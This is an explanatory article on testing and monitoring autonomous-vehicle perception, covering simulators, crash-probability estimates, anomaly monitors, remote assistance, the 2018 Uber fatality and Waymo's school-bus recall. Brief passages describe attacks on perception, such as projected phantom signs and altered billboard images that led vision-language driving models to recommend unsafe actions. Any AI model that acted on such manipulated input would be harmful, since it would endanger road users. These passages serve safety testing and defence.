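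Koopman's team found a weakness of this kind that was confined to people in bright yellow clothing. Koopman's *Safety Validation and Edge Case Testing for Autonomous Vehicles (Slides)* also explains ways to augment image inputs to make perception more robust. Training on blurred copies may raise the low scores a little, but if the training data contain hardly anyone in yellow, the developer needs to add images of such people.

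The result for recoloured cars is consistent with this. Woodlief and colleagues' tool did not change clothing, and a detector may cope with cars of any colour because it was trained on so many.

Blurring is unlikely to expose the printed actor as a false detection. The detector gives him a score of 0.88, so the same blur would lower it to 0.78, still well above the threshold. Blurring finds detections that are nearly lost, but finding a confident mistake requires a test with a known right answer, such as the picture on the bus.

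### Building a scene

Recorded images do not change with the car's actions. If the car brakes, the bus should be further ahead in the next frame, but the recording continues as before. A simulator generates each new frame based on what the car has done, and it has the correct list of objects because it placed them. Cognata, the firm behind the picture of cyclists on a van, sells this sort of simulator to carmakers. Much academic work uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

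In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used the CARLA simulator to test how soon detectors recognise a stop sign. They drove a simulated car towards the sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) and ran five detectors on the camera images. They used three values each for cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and its direction, and four degrees of obstruction, which gave 3^5 × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios had harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction, including graffiti on the sign.

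The car passed if the average confidence of the five detectors reached 0.75 before the car was within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres, and didn't drop below 0.75 after that. In clear weather, with a parked ambulance hiding part of the sign, the average was about zero at that distance and passed 0.75 only within 14 metres. With the same obstruction on a rainy night, the average rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and rose again as the car approached. A planner that acted on those numbers might start braking and then release the brakes.

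The pass rule is strict because it averages the scores of five detectors. If four detectors score the sign at 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the car fails, though a car with any one of the four would have stopped. The rule is lenient in heavy rain because the researchers used the stopping distance for a dry road in every scenario. Their own formula gives nearly 51 metres for wet asphalt, so some of the rainy scenarios that passed should probably have failed.

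They also made two drives with a real car, with a person standing partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 about 10 metres from the sign before recovering. At 25 mph, it stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres. The simulation had produced both patterns, which is encouraging, but two drives are too few to show whether it produces them as often as they occur on real roads.

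### Shadows that look like lane lines

A simulator can also render a scene twice, with and without one feature, so every test has a control. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) does this in CARLA for features that disturb lane detection. The benchmark has 14 types of illusion in 94 simulated scenes. Some hide the lane markings. Others, such as tyre marks, long asphalt repairs, or strips of sunlight between the shadows of a railing, look like lane markings. As with the printed actor, the camera records these patterns correctly but the software misidentifies them.

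The researchers trained seven lane detectors on ordinary simulated images and tested them on both versions of the scenes. Accuracy here is the share of lane points a detector places within 20 pixels of the right position. The F1 score combines the share of reported lanes that are correct with the share of real lanes the detector finds. The table gives the average loss across the seven detectors.

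| Illusion | Loss of accuracy (points) | Loss of F1 score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage, tyre marks and guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| People and vehicles in front of the markings | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadows reduced accuracy the most, and Zhang and colleagues call them the most disruptive, but reflections reduced F1 score slightly more. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.5 points at the mildest of five illusion strengths and by 19 points at the strongest.

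They then let two complete driving systems steer through eight of the scenes. A run counted as a failure if the car drifted more than 0.285 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. LMDrive, which uses a model trained on images and language, failed 77.5 per cent of the time with illusions and 11.25 per cent without. Road damage made openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, drift that far in 92 per cent of frames, and tyre marks led it into a wall. Yet road damage had affected the seven detectors the least. This is a reason not to judge an error only by its effect on a perception score, though the comparison is loose because openpilot has its own lane detection and the researchers do not give its failure rate on clean roads.

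### Searching for the settings that fail

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible, which Vassilev and colleagues name as a basic limit of their design. They suggest random sampling or a search that starts from the scenarios with the worst results. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies and found that those looking for corner cases usually combine a search algorithm with a simulator.

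Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, search for perception errors that look minor on paper but cause a crash. They run a scenario in CARLA without images, give the planner the true list of vehicles, and then corrupt the list. The search has four steps:

1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole run. If nothing goes wrong, try another vehicle.
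2. If the car crashes, find the latest moment at which hiding can start and still cause a crash. The search does this by repeatedly halving the interval.
3. Find the earliest moment at which hiding can end, in the same way.
4. Restore the hidden vehicle for random parts of the remaining gap, with small errors in its position and direction. Keep a change if the perception score goes up and the car still crashes, and repeat.

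Halving saves a lot of computing. In a ten-second run at ten frames a second, a gap has about 5,000 possible combinations of start and end, but finding each end by halving takes about seven runs, or about 14 in total. This assumes that hiding a vehicle for longer never makes the car safer, which is usually reasonable, although a planner could in principle take a different and safer path.

The search found such errors for two planners in several urban and highway scenarios. The perception score was either the one researchers use to rank detectors on nuScenes or a variant that penalises long unbroken gaps. A developer who picks a detector by that score could therefore pick one whose rare mistakes are the dangerous ones. However, the failures were isolated, which suggests that slightly different errors would often do no harm. Finding these failures also does not show that they are common on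 the road.

### Weighting each failure by how likely it is

A search can produce thousands of crashes without showing how often any of them would happen. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, write the chance of a crash as

P(A | θ) = Σ P(A | X) × P(X | θ),

where θ is the operational design domain, X is one complete scenario and A is a crash. For each scenario, the formula multiplies the chance that the car crashes in it by the chance that it occurs on the road, and then adds up the results.

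Suppose one in every 10,000 buses a car passes has a life-size picture of a person on it, seen close by and in good light, and the car brakes hard for 20 per cent of these pictures. It then brakes hard for two buses in 100,000. A simulator that showed pictures at the same rate would need about a million buses to produce 20 hard stops. If it puts a picture on every second bus, it needs about 200. Pictures then appear 5,000 times as often as on the road, so each stop counts as 1/5,000 of a stop. The estimate is 20/5,000 stops in 200 buses, which is again two in 100,000.

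This technique, called importance sampling, lets simulation avoid the hundreds of millions of miles needed to measure the death rate directly. It depends on knowing how common the pictures are. If one bus in 1,000 carries such a picture, rather than an assumed one in 10,000, the true rate is ten times higher than the estimate. More simulation would not correct this error, so someone has to measure the frequency by counting real buses.

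Sun and colleagues focus on finding crashes, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The program controls the vehicles around the car under test and earns a reward only when there is a crash, so it learns to drive aggressively towards that car. The researchers then group the crashes by similarity and pick typical ones from each group, along with any that fit no group, for engineers to study.

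Weighting alone cannot turn these runs into a crash rate. The trained vehicles always choose the action with the highest expected reward, so other dangerous actions have no chance of occurring, and weighting cannot account for the scenarios they would create. Estimating the rate requires some randomness in the vehicles' actions.

The study also leaves out perception on purpose, because its subject is decision-making. Its simulation describes each vehicle by position, speed and heading and contains no images, so a picture on a bus would have no effect.

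One way to account for perception is to use an error model, which predicts what a detector would get wrong in a given scene. Sadeghi and colleagues trained a small network on the mistakes that a camera-and-lidar detector made on nuScenes, so that it could predict which cars the detector would miss and how far it would misplace the others. They used the network to tune their driving system before the search. Such a model is fast, but it can only reproduce the kinds of error in its training data.

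### How far simulated images resemble real ones

A detector may fail in a simulator because the scene is difficult, or because the images look unlike anything in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, that its weather is greatly simplified, and that its camera images stay sharp at speeds where a real camera's would blur.

Zhang and colleagues measured the difference in F1 scores by training the lane detector LaneATT on three sets of real road images and on their own simulated ones.

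| Real dataset | Trained and tested on real images | Trained on simulated, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on simulated | Trained on real, then simulated, tested on simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.8 | 91.6 | 48.3 | 62.9 |
| CULane | 76.7 | 69.3 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| LLAMAS | 93.7 | 89.2 | 58.3 | 67.0 |

They conclude that the gap between simulated and real images is comparatively small. That is fair for training, since a detector trained only on simulated images lost between 5 and 7 points on real ones. But testers usually do the opposite and run a detector trained on real roads in the simulator. Scores in that direction were between 48 and 58.

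The look of the images explains only part of that drop. The simulated test set is full of illusions, and even on the clean scenes, a smaller version of LaneATT trained on simulated images from the start scored only about 54. The gain from extra training on ordinary simulated images is a better measure of how much the look matters. That training raised scores by 9 to 15 points, so the unfamiliar look of the simulator, or of its roads, probably lowers a real-world detector's score by about that much. The illusions lowered scores by about 10 points on average, so a tester who compared real clean roads with simulated illusions could not tell the two effects apart. Rendering each scene twice removes much of this problem, because both versions come from the same simulator.

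Human judgment is a poor check on the realism of simulated images. When 100 volunteers rated how natural the images looked on a five-point scale, the simulated ones averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98, but a detector can still respond to differences in texture that a person does not notice in three seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt four of the routes on a tabletop track. A small robot steered by LaneATT completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. A second robot, using a model trained on images and language, completed 23 runs without illusions and 4 with them. The effect therefore also occurs outside the simulator, at least for these robots. Their driving was very different from that of a car in traffic, though, as the first robot moved at 0.2 metres per second and adjusted its steering twice a second.

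A tester can put a real photograph of an actor on the side of a simulated bus, but the pedestrians in the street are computer-drawn. If the detector was trained on real streets, the photograph could resemble the people in its training images more closely than the pedestrians do. The detector might then report the photograph as a person and miss the pedestrians, and the test would exaggerate both errors.

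Generative AI might make simulated people more convincing, and Vassilev and colleagues suggest it for weather and motion blur. A generative world model, a network trained on recorded driving, goes further by generating the next frames of video in response to what the car does, so nobody has to build the street by hand. This makes testing harder because the correct answer is no longer certain. An ordinary simulator has a list of every object it placed, but a generated street may include a face on a shop poster that nobody specified. Woodlief and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale when they used a network to paint over a car they had removed and had no reliable labels for what it painted. A human can label the generated frames, but that again takes 90 minutes per image. A model trained on recordings with few bus adverts will probably also generate few of them.

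### What a search cannot reach

Better images would not widen the range of changes that a search covers. Sadeghi and colleagues' search can hide, shift or turn a vehicle, but it cannot add one that isn't there, so it will never find a crash caused by a false pedestrian, however long it runs. The researchers point out that other choices are possible, and adding false objects would take only a small change to the program once someone thought of it.

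Zhang and colleagues tried to base their choice of illusions on evidence. They looked at American and British crash records that list shadows, glare and blocked views among the causes, at how often each illusion appears in large driving datasets, and at when openpilot's lane perception had failed. This is better than relying on the designers' imagination, and it would catch any feature that often leads to crashes. But crash records don't include cases where a car stops hard for a poster and no other vehicle hits it.

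## Recognising an unfamiliar scene while driving

No developer can test a car on every scene, but on-board software called a run-time monitor might detect that a scene is unlike the training data, so that the car can slow down or request help. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish online detection, which has to work in real time, from offline detection, in which a developer runs the software on recordings to find scenes worth labelling. A false alarm offline wastes about a minute of an annotator's time, while a false alarm online may make the car brake.

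Rahmani and colleagues point out that a strange object far from the road is an anomaly but causes no difficulty, while ordinary conditions can be dangerous when they occur together.

### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The simplest monitors use the detector's own confidence. For each object, the network computes a raw number for every category, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If z_k is the raw number for category k, its probability is

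p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all categories j. The unfamiliarity score is u = 1 − max p_k, or one minus the highest probability. The monitor raises an alarm if u is above a fixed threshold, which the developer might set so that only 5 per cent of familiar objects exceed it. Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, describe this comparison of softmax values with a threshold as a baseline method. Here it is with invented numbers for two objects and a threshold of 0.5.

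| Object | Person | Background | Cyclist | Vehicle | Highest probability | u | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor printed on a bus | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | no |
| Sofa on the road | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.69 | yes |

Softmax discards some useful information. If all four of the actor's raw numbers were 5 lower, the evidence for every category would be much weaker, but his probabilities would be the same. Some later methods therefore use the raw numbers directly. Others train the network to output a separate confidence value, or compare several versions of the network and treat disagreement as a warning.

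Reconstruction methods use a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. A developer trains it on ordinary streets, so it should rebuild a car well and a bear badly. The unfamiliarity score is the reconstruction error, for example the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. A related method generates a new street image from the perception system's labels and compares it with the camera image to find objects the system has mislabelled. If the system has labelled a sofa as road, the generated image shows bare road where the camera image shows the sofa.

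A third approach treats an object as unfamiliar if its features are far from those of every familiar category. Features are the long list of numbers that a network computes to describe an object before assigning it a category. The developer records the average features μ of each familiar category and a matrix Σ of how the features vary together. For a new object with features f, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a category is (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ). With a single feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the average.

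The newest methods use features from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of images, often with text. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with captions. A monitor can compare part of a street image with phrases such as "road", "car" and "person", and raise an alarm if none of them fits well. Because of the foundation model's broad training, the monitor can have useful features for a sofa even if no sofa appears in the driving data.

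### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers mostly test these methods on anomaly segmentation, in which the software scores how unfamiliar each pixel is. Fishyscapes, one of the main benchmarks, has a Static part, with foreign objects pasted into street images, and a Lost & Found part, with real objects left on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan includes RoadAnomaly21, which *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes as challenging because its anomalies vary widely in kind, position, size and appearance.

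Two measures matter most here. The false-positive rate is the share of familiar pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are unfamiliar, averaged over many thresholds. *OoDDINO* (2025) lists these results for Fishyscapes, in per cent:

| Method | Static, false positives | Static, average precision | Lost & Found, false positives | Lost & Found, average precision |
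|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2017) | 23.3 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 40.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | 11.7 | 27.4 | 11.2 | 56.6 |
| DenseHybrid (2022) | 4.2 | 76.2 | 5.1 | 69.8 |
| PEBAL (2022) | 1.5 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 58.8 |
| RPL (2023) | 0.9 | 92.5 | 2.5 | 70.6 |

Detection has improved greatly, but more on pasted objects than on real ones. A pasted object can have unnatural edges or lighting, which a network may detect without recognising that the object is foreign. For example, PEBAL's average precision is 16 points higher than DenseHybrid's on pasted objects but 11 points lower on real ones.

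Language helps systems detect real objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) adds features from a vision-language model to an existing method, Mask2Anomaly. Average precision rose from 46.0 to 69.5 on Lost & Found and by 6.4 points on RoadAnomaly21, but 69.5 is still slightly below the figure for RPL, which is three years older. The comparison is loose because developers train the methods differently. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) sorts methods by whether they retrain the main network, train an extra one, or use outlier exposure, which means training on examples of foreign objects. Training with outlier exposure is therefore close to the test itself.

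CODA, a collection of driving scenes with unusual objects, is now also used to train and test models that answer questions about a scene in words. *AppleVLM* (2026) reports that the CODA-LM version of the collection has 9,768 real driving images, each with a question and answer written by ChatGPT. GPT-4 then grades a model's answers for correctness from 1 to 100. This tests whether a model can describe a strange scene, but a fluent answer with one invented pedestrian might still earn a good grade. The AppleVLM driving model is also trained on CODA-LM, so those scenes are no longer unfamiliar to it.

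A vision-language model could in principle identify a man as part of an advert, since captions on the internet often mention adverts. However, *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2025) describes simulations in which specially altered images on bus shelters and billboards made three such models recommend unsafe actions.

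### One correct alarm in 500

A monitor that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and raises false alarms in 5 per cent of familiar ones sounds good. Its alarms would nevertheless almost always be wrong if unfamiliar scenes were rare. Let one scene in 10,000 be unfamiliar, and take a million scenes:

| | Scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
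| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms are correct, or one in 527. If each scene lasts ten seconds, the car gets 18 false alarms an hour and encounters an unfamiliar scene about once every 28 hours. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

Even the best false-positive rates on Fishyscapes would be too high. At 0.9 per cent, about one alarm in 95 would be correct, and at 2.5 per cent, about one in 264. Those rates are also measured per pixel, not per scene. In an image of 2.1 million pixels, 0.9 per cent is nearly 19,000 falsely flagged pixels, more than a nearby adult covers. Software can discard scattered pixels as specks, but pixels that form one patch look like an obstacle, and a pixel score alone does not distinguish the two cases.

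Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms if their errors were independent. Two monitors like the one in the table would then both raise a false alarm in 0.25 per cent of familiar scenes and both detect 90 per cent of unfamiliar ones, so about one joint alarm in 29 would be correct. Two networks trained on the same images probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. The gain should be larger when the monitors measure different things, such as colour and distance.

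False alarms also matter less if the car's response to them is minor. A car can save a recording or ease off the accelerator 18 times an hour without much harm, but it cannot stop in traffic that often.

### Why the printed actor looks familiar

None of the four methods is likely to flag the actor on the bus, even at a low threshold. His confidence score is high, so u is only 0.12. A reconstruction network that has learned to rebuild pedestrians will rebuild him too. If the perception system has labelled him as a person, an image generated from those labels will also show a person there. His features must lie close to the pedestrian average for the detector to have scored him so highly. CLIP's features match a photograph of a man with the word "person" because CLIP learned from photographs.

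Breitenstein and colleagues rank unusual situations by how hard they are to detect, from faulty pixels through unknown objects to strange scenes and sequences of events. They put a tree lying in the street at the scene level, above an unknown object such as a bear, because the tree is a familiar object in an unusual place. The actor is harder to classify because real people often stand beside buses, and the unusual feature is his relation to the panel behind him.

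The benchmarks also give a monitor no credit for flagging the man in the bus advert. They test whether it finds objects outside the known categories, and people and buses are both known categories. If the annotators treated the advert as part of the bus, a monitor that flagged it would lose points.

### Light, context, surface and depth

A check for pictures has to look for signs of a picture instead of signs of unfamiliarity. The team at Ben-Gurion University that projected a pedestrian onto a road also built such a check, called GhostBusters. It takes an object that the detector has already found and passes it to four small networks:

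- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because a projected sign glows more than a painted one.
- The context network receives the surroundings with the object itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign would make sense there.
- The surface network receives the object in full colour, and looks for bricks or leaves showing through it.
- The depth network receives the apparent movement of each part of the image between frames, the same cue that could expose a painted wall.

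A fifth network combines the results of the other four and decides whether the object is real. Separating the four tasks prevents the system from relying on the easiest clue, such as brightness. At least one of the four gave a different result from the others on 90 per cent of the test images, so they were evidently not all using the same clue.

GhostBusters recognised 99.4 per cent of the projected signs in a set of 5,108 test images, without rejecting any real ones. A single network trained for the same task recognised 97.6 per cent. Adding GhostBusters to seven road-sign detectors cut the share of projections that fooled them from about 90 per cent to under 1 per cent on average. Checking a sign takes about 1.2 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, fast enough for a moving car.

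These results are for road signs at night. The researchers recorded the real signs on city streets and the false ones by driving past projections on nine surfaces. The test images came from the same two sets of recordings as the training images, so the result is weak evidence of performance on any other surface. No real signs were rejected, but even if all 5,108 images had shown real signs and been independent, the true rate of wrong rejections could be as high as one in 1,700, at 95 per cent confidence.

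The printed actor would test each of the four networks differently. The light network would find little difference between him and a real person, because ink reflects daylight much as clothes do. A smooth bus panel has few marks for the surface network to detect. The height of his feet above the road could help the context network, though the same cue would make it more likely to mistake real people on the back of a truck for pictures. Depth should help more with people than with signs, since a real sign is also flat. A developer could retrain the system on posters and pedestrians, but the figures for signs don't show how accurate it would be on them.

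### Comparing sensors and successive frames

Other monitors check whether the parts of a perception system agree with one another. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a monitor that compares the parts' outputs, records which comparisons fail, and searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain those failures. It needs no information about how any part works. Other versions estimate how likely each fault is, or use a network trained to find the faulty part.

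Their simplest example has three outputs: obstacles from the camera, obstacles from the lidar, and the fused list. If the lidar and the fused list agree but the camera differs, a single fault in the camera's output explains the mismatch. With the bus, the camera software reports a man, the lidar software reports only a bus, and the fusion software keeps the man. The lidar now disagrees with the other two, so the explanation with the fewest faults is that the lidar's output is wrong, although it is the only correct output of the three. To avoid this, the developer has to specify in the monitor that the fused list depends on the camera, or add a test of shape.

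Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors in simulation on Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The monitors usually ran in under 5 milliseconds and, in realistic scenarios, gave enough notice to stop the car before a crash. The researchers chose which failures to recreate, so the tests show that the method works for known kinds of fault.

Their framework can also compare outputs over time, which works well for brief errors. *Vulnerable road user detection* (2019) notes that tracking can remove a false detection caused by a reflection if the reflection has gone by the next frame. An advert on a bus stays where it is, so it is more useful to check whether the supposed pedestrian moves like one. A figure that travels at 40 km/h and keeps exactly the same distance from the bus's rear wheel for three seconds is either printed on the bus or riding on it. This check does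 not work when the bus is parked, and it would also reject a real person clinging to the outside of a vehicle.

### What the car should do next

An alarm is useful only if the car has a safe response. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman accepts that an edge case may leave a robotaxi unable to continue, but says it must respond without creating unreasonable risk. He cites a Cruise robotaxi that hit a woman and then, in a movement meant to improve safety after the crash, dragged her while she was trapped underneath, causing further serious injury. Pulling over can therefore be unsafe, because the software that plans it may have misunderstood the same scene.

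When a detected person may be a picture, braking hard would repeat the original mistake, but ignoring the detection could kill someone if the person is real. Slowing gently is a better first step. With gentle braking, a car needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 12 metres from 30 km/h. The lower speed gives the lidar and the depth check more time, and keeps a stop possible if the person is real.

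If the doubt remains, the car can contact a remote assistant. Koopman regards such people as essential to robotaxi safety at present, and says their help has to meet four conditions:

1. The car must request help when it needs it.
2. The assistant must understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant must have enough time and control to resolve it.
4. The company must keep the assistant's own mistakes rare, because the car may have no way to correct them.

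In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven autonomous-vehicle companies questions about remote assistance. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that Aurora's staff can only advise its driverless trucks, for example about an unusual road closure, and cannot steer or brake. If nobody answers, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. May Mobility says its staff suggest or approve driving choices, which the car can reject, adjust or delay. Of the three companies, Tesla describes giving its operators the most control. They can change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

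Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. They answer requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and a car can reject their advice. Waymo's reply to a senator adds that their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds", and the car usually resolves the question itself before the answer arrives.

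The first condition is the hardest to meet with the printed actor. Koopman warns that learned systems tend to be over-confident about edge cases, and a pedestrian score of 0.88 would not prompt the car to request help. The car would brake first, and might then request help only because it was stuck. Waymo says that its cars request help in ambiguous situations even when they could proceed confidently. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help.

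A person could recognise the film advert at a glance, but other cases need more background. Koopman's examples include a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier, and a pedestrian on the ground who may have tripped or been hit. Zoox replied that its assistants can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see what the car plans to do. This gives them good information about the present moment, but it does not show how much of the preceding minute they normally review.

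Remote help is too slow to prevent a sudden stop. A car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in five seconds, and Waymo says the requests are not meant for avoiding collisions. The senator's office puts more weight on transmission delay, which averages 150 milliseconds one way for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds. This could matter for remote driving, but the delay is short compared with the seconds an assistant needs to read the scene. Koopman thinks a complex scene could take tens of seconds.

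The companies say that their cars would reject dangerous advice. The senator's office doubts this, citing a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it wrong information. The case shows that the car's check can fail along with the assistant's, but not how often this happens. Waymo retrains its assistants every six months and immediately withdraws the certification of any who make a mistake. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that the programme follows the industry's recommended practice, but neither these policies nor the audit shows what share of the assistants' answers are wrong.

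The base rate also limits how often a car can ask an assistant for help. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, which at an assumed average of 15 mph means about 1,600 cars in motion at any time, or 23 per assistant. If each car sent a request for every one of the 18 false alarms an hour in the example above, each assistant would receive one about every nine seconds. Assistants would get fewer requests if cars settled most questions themselves, but they would not catch the questions a car settled wrongly. Koopman also warns that a power cut can make many robotaxis request help at once, so a company that staffs for the average hour may have nobody free.

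## What vehicles in service have shown

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, obtained the car's log, and its report lists how the software classified her at each moment before the impact.

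### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The log shows no sensor fault. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane. Herzberg came from the median on its left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | not moving |
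| 4.2 | vehicle | not moving |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | not moving |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane, beside the car |
| 1.5 | other | not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

"Other" was the software's type for an unknown object. The radar made the first detection and the lidar supplied all the later types.

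The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the sensors had already found it. The goal depended on the object's type. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of driving along that lane, while an unknown object had no goal. Whenever the software changed the object's type, it stopped using the old history and started again from the current position.

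A single position doesn't show speed or direction. Even one second of history would have shown Herzberg heading towards the car's lane, since a person crossing at walking pace moves about 1.4 metres in that time. But the software changed her type at least seven times. When the type briefly stayed the same, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software had only a few tenths of a second of history, and it predicted that she would travel along the left lane like a vehicle or a cyclist. Presumably it gave more weight to the goal it assumed for those types than to the distance she had moved, which at walking pace is less than half a metre.

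The software therefore listed Herzberg as an obstacle, but never as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the absence of a crosswalk, because Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But the NTSB also explains in its report that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for anyone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The changing classification was at least as important a cause as the lack of a rule for jaywalkers. The bicycle may have contributed, since a person pushing one looks like neither an ordinary pedestrian nor a cyclist, though the investigators do not say so.

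A one-day count in June 2018 recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists crossing that stretch of road, although a concert nearby probably raised the numbers. Uber's cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its type changes. This helps with any object that the software keeps reclassifying, whether or not a bicycle is involved.

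### Why the car did not brake

The car had enough time to stop. Uber limited deceleration under automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the software could increase the deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a stop from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, so the car would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. By then it had been detecting Herzberg for more than three seconds.

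When the software first placed the pedestrian fully in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres, so full braking might just have saved her. But if the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, the car would have hit her at about 15 mph.

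The software held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". In an emergency, the software was meant to use that second to check the hazard and look for another path, while the human operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators it added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. After the second had passed, the car could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

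The delay in Uber's braking software traded off false positives against false negatives, as a detector's threshold does. It would have filtered out a reflection that lasted half a second, but not the actor printed on the bus.

The design relied on the operator to prevent a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo simulated that braking with 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car avoided her in 17, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so this is a best case. Uber has since made Volvo's braking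 available during automated driving and allowed its own software to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe.

Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, but its records do not show how much harm they had caused. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. Unnecessary braking can cause such crashes, but so can necessary braking when the driver behind is too close. The 47 crashes in the federal investigation of Hondas are similarly inconclusive, because they are only possibly related to unexpected braking.

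### School buses that the cars had detected

American school buses have flashing red lights and a folding stop sign, called a stop arm, which the driver extends while children get on or off. Texas law requires other drivers to stop and stay stopped until the signals end.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a side street for a stopped school bus, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

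Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that was stopped or stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road, which is a traffic violation. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction software changed.

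By this account, the perception system had detected the bus and the error came later, in prediction and planning, so more pictures of school buses in the training set might not have helped. A better test would have been to run each new release through the same scenes with stopped buses and check that the car stayed still until the stop arm folded.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the software recall on 10 December as a legal notice, and no car had to go to a workshop. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

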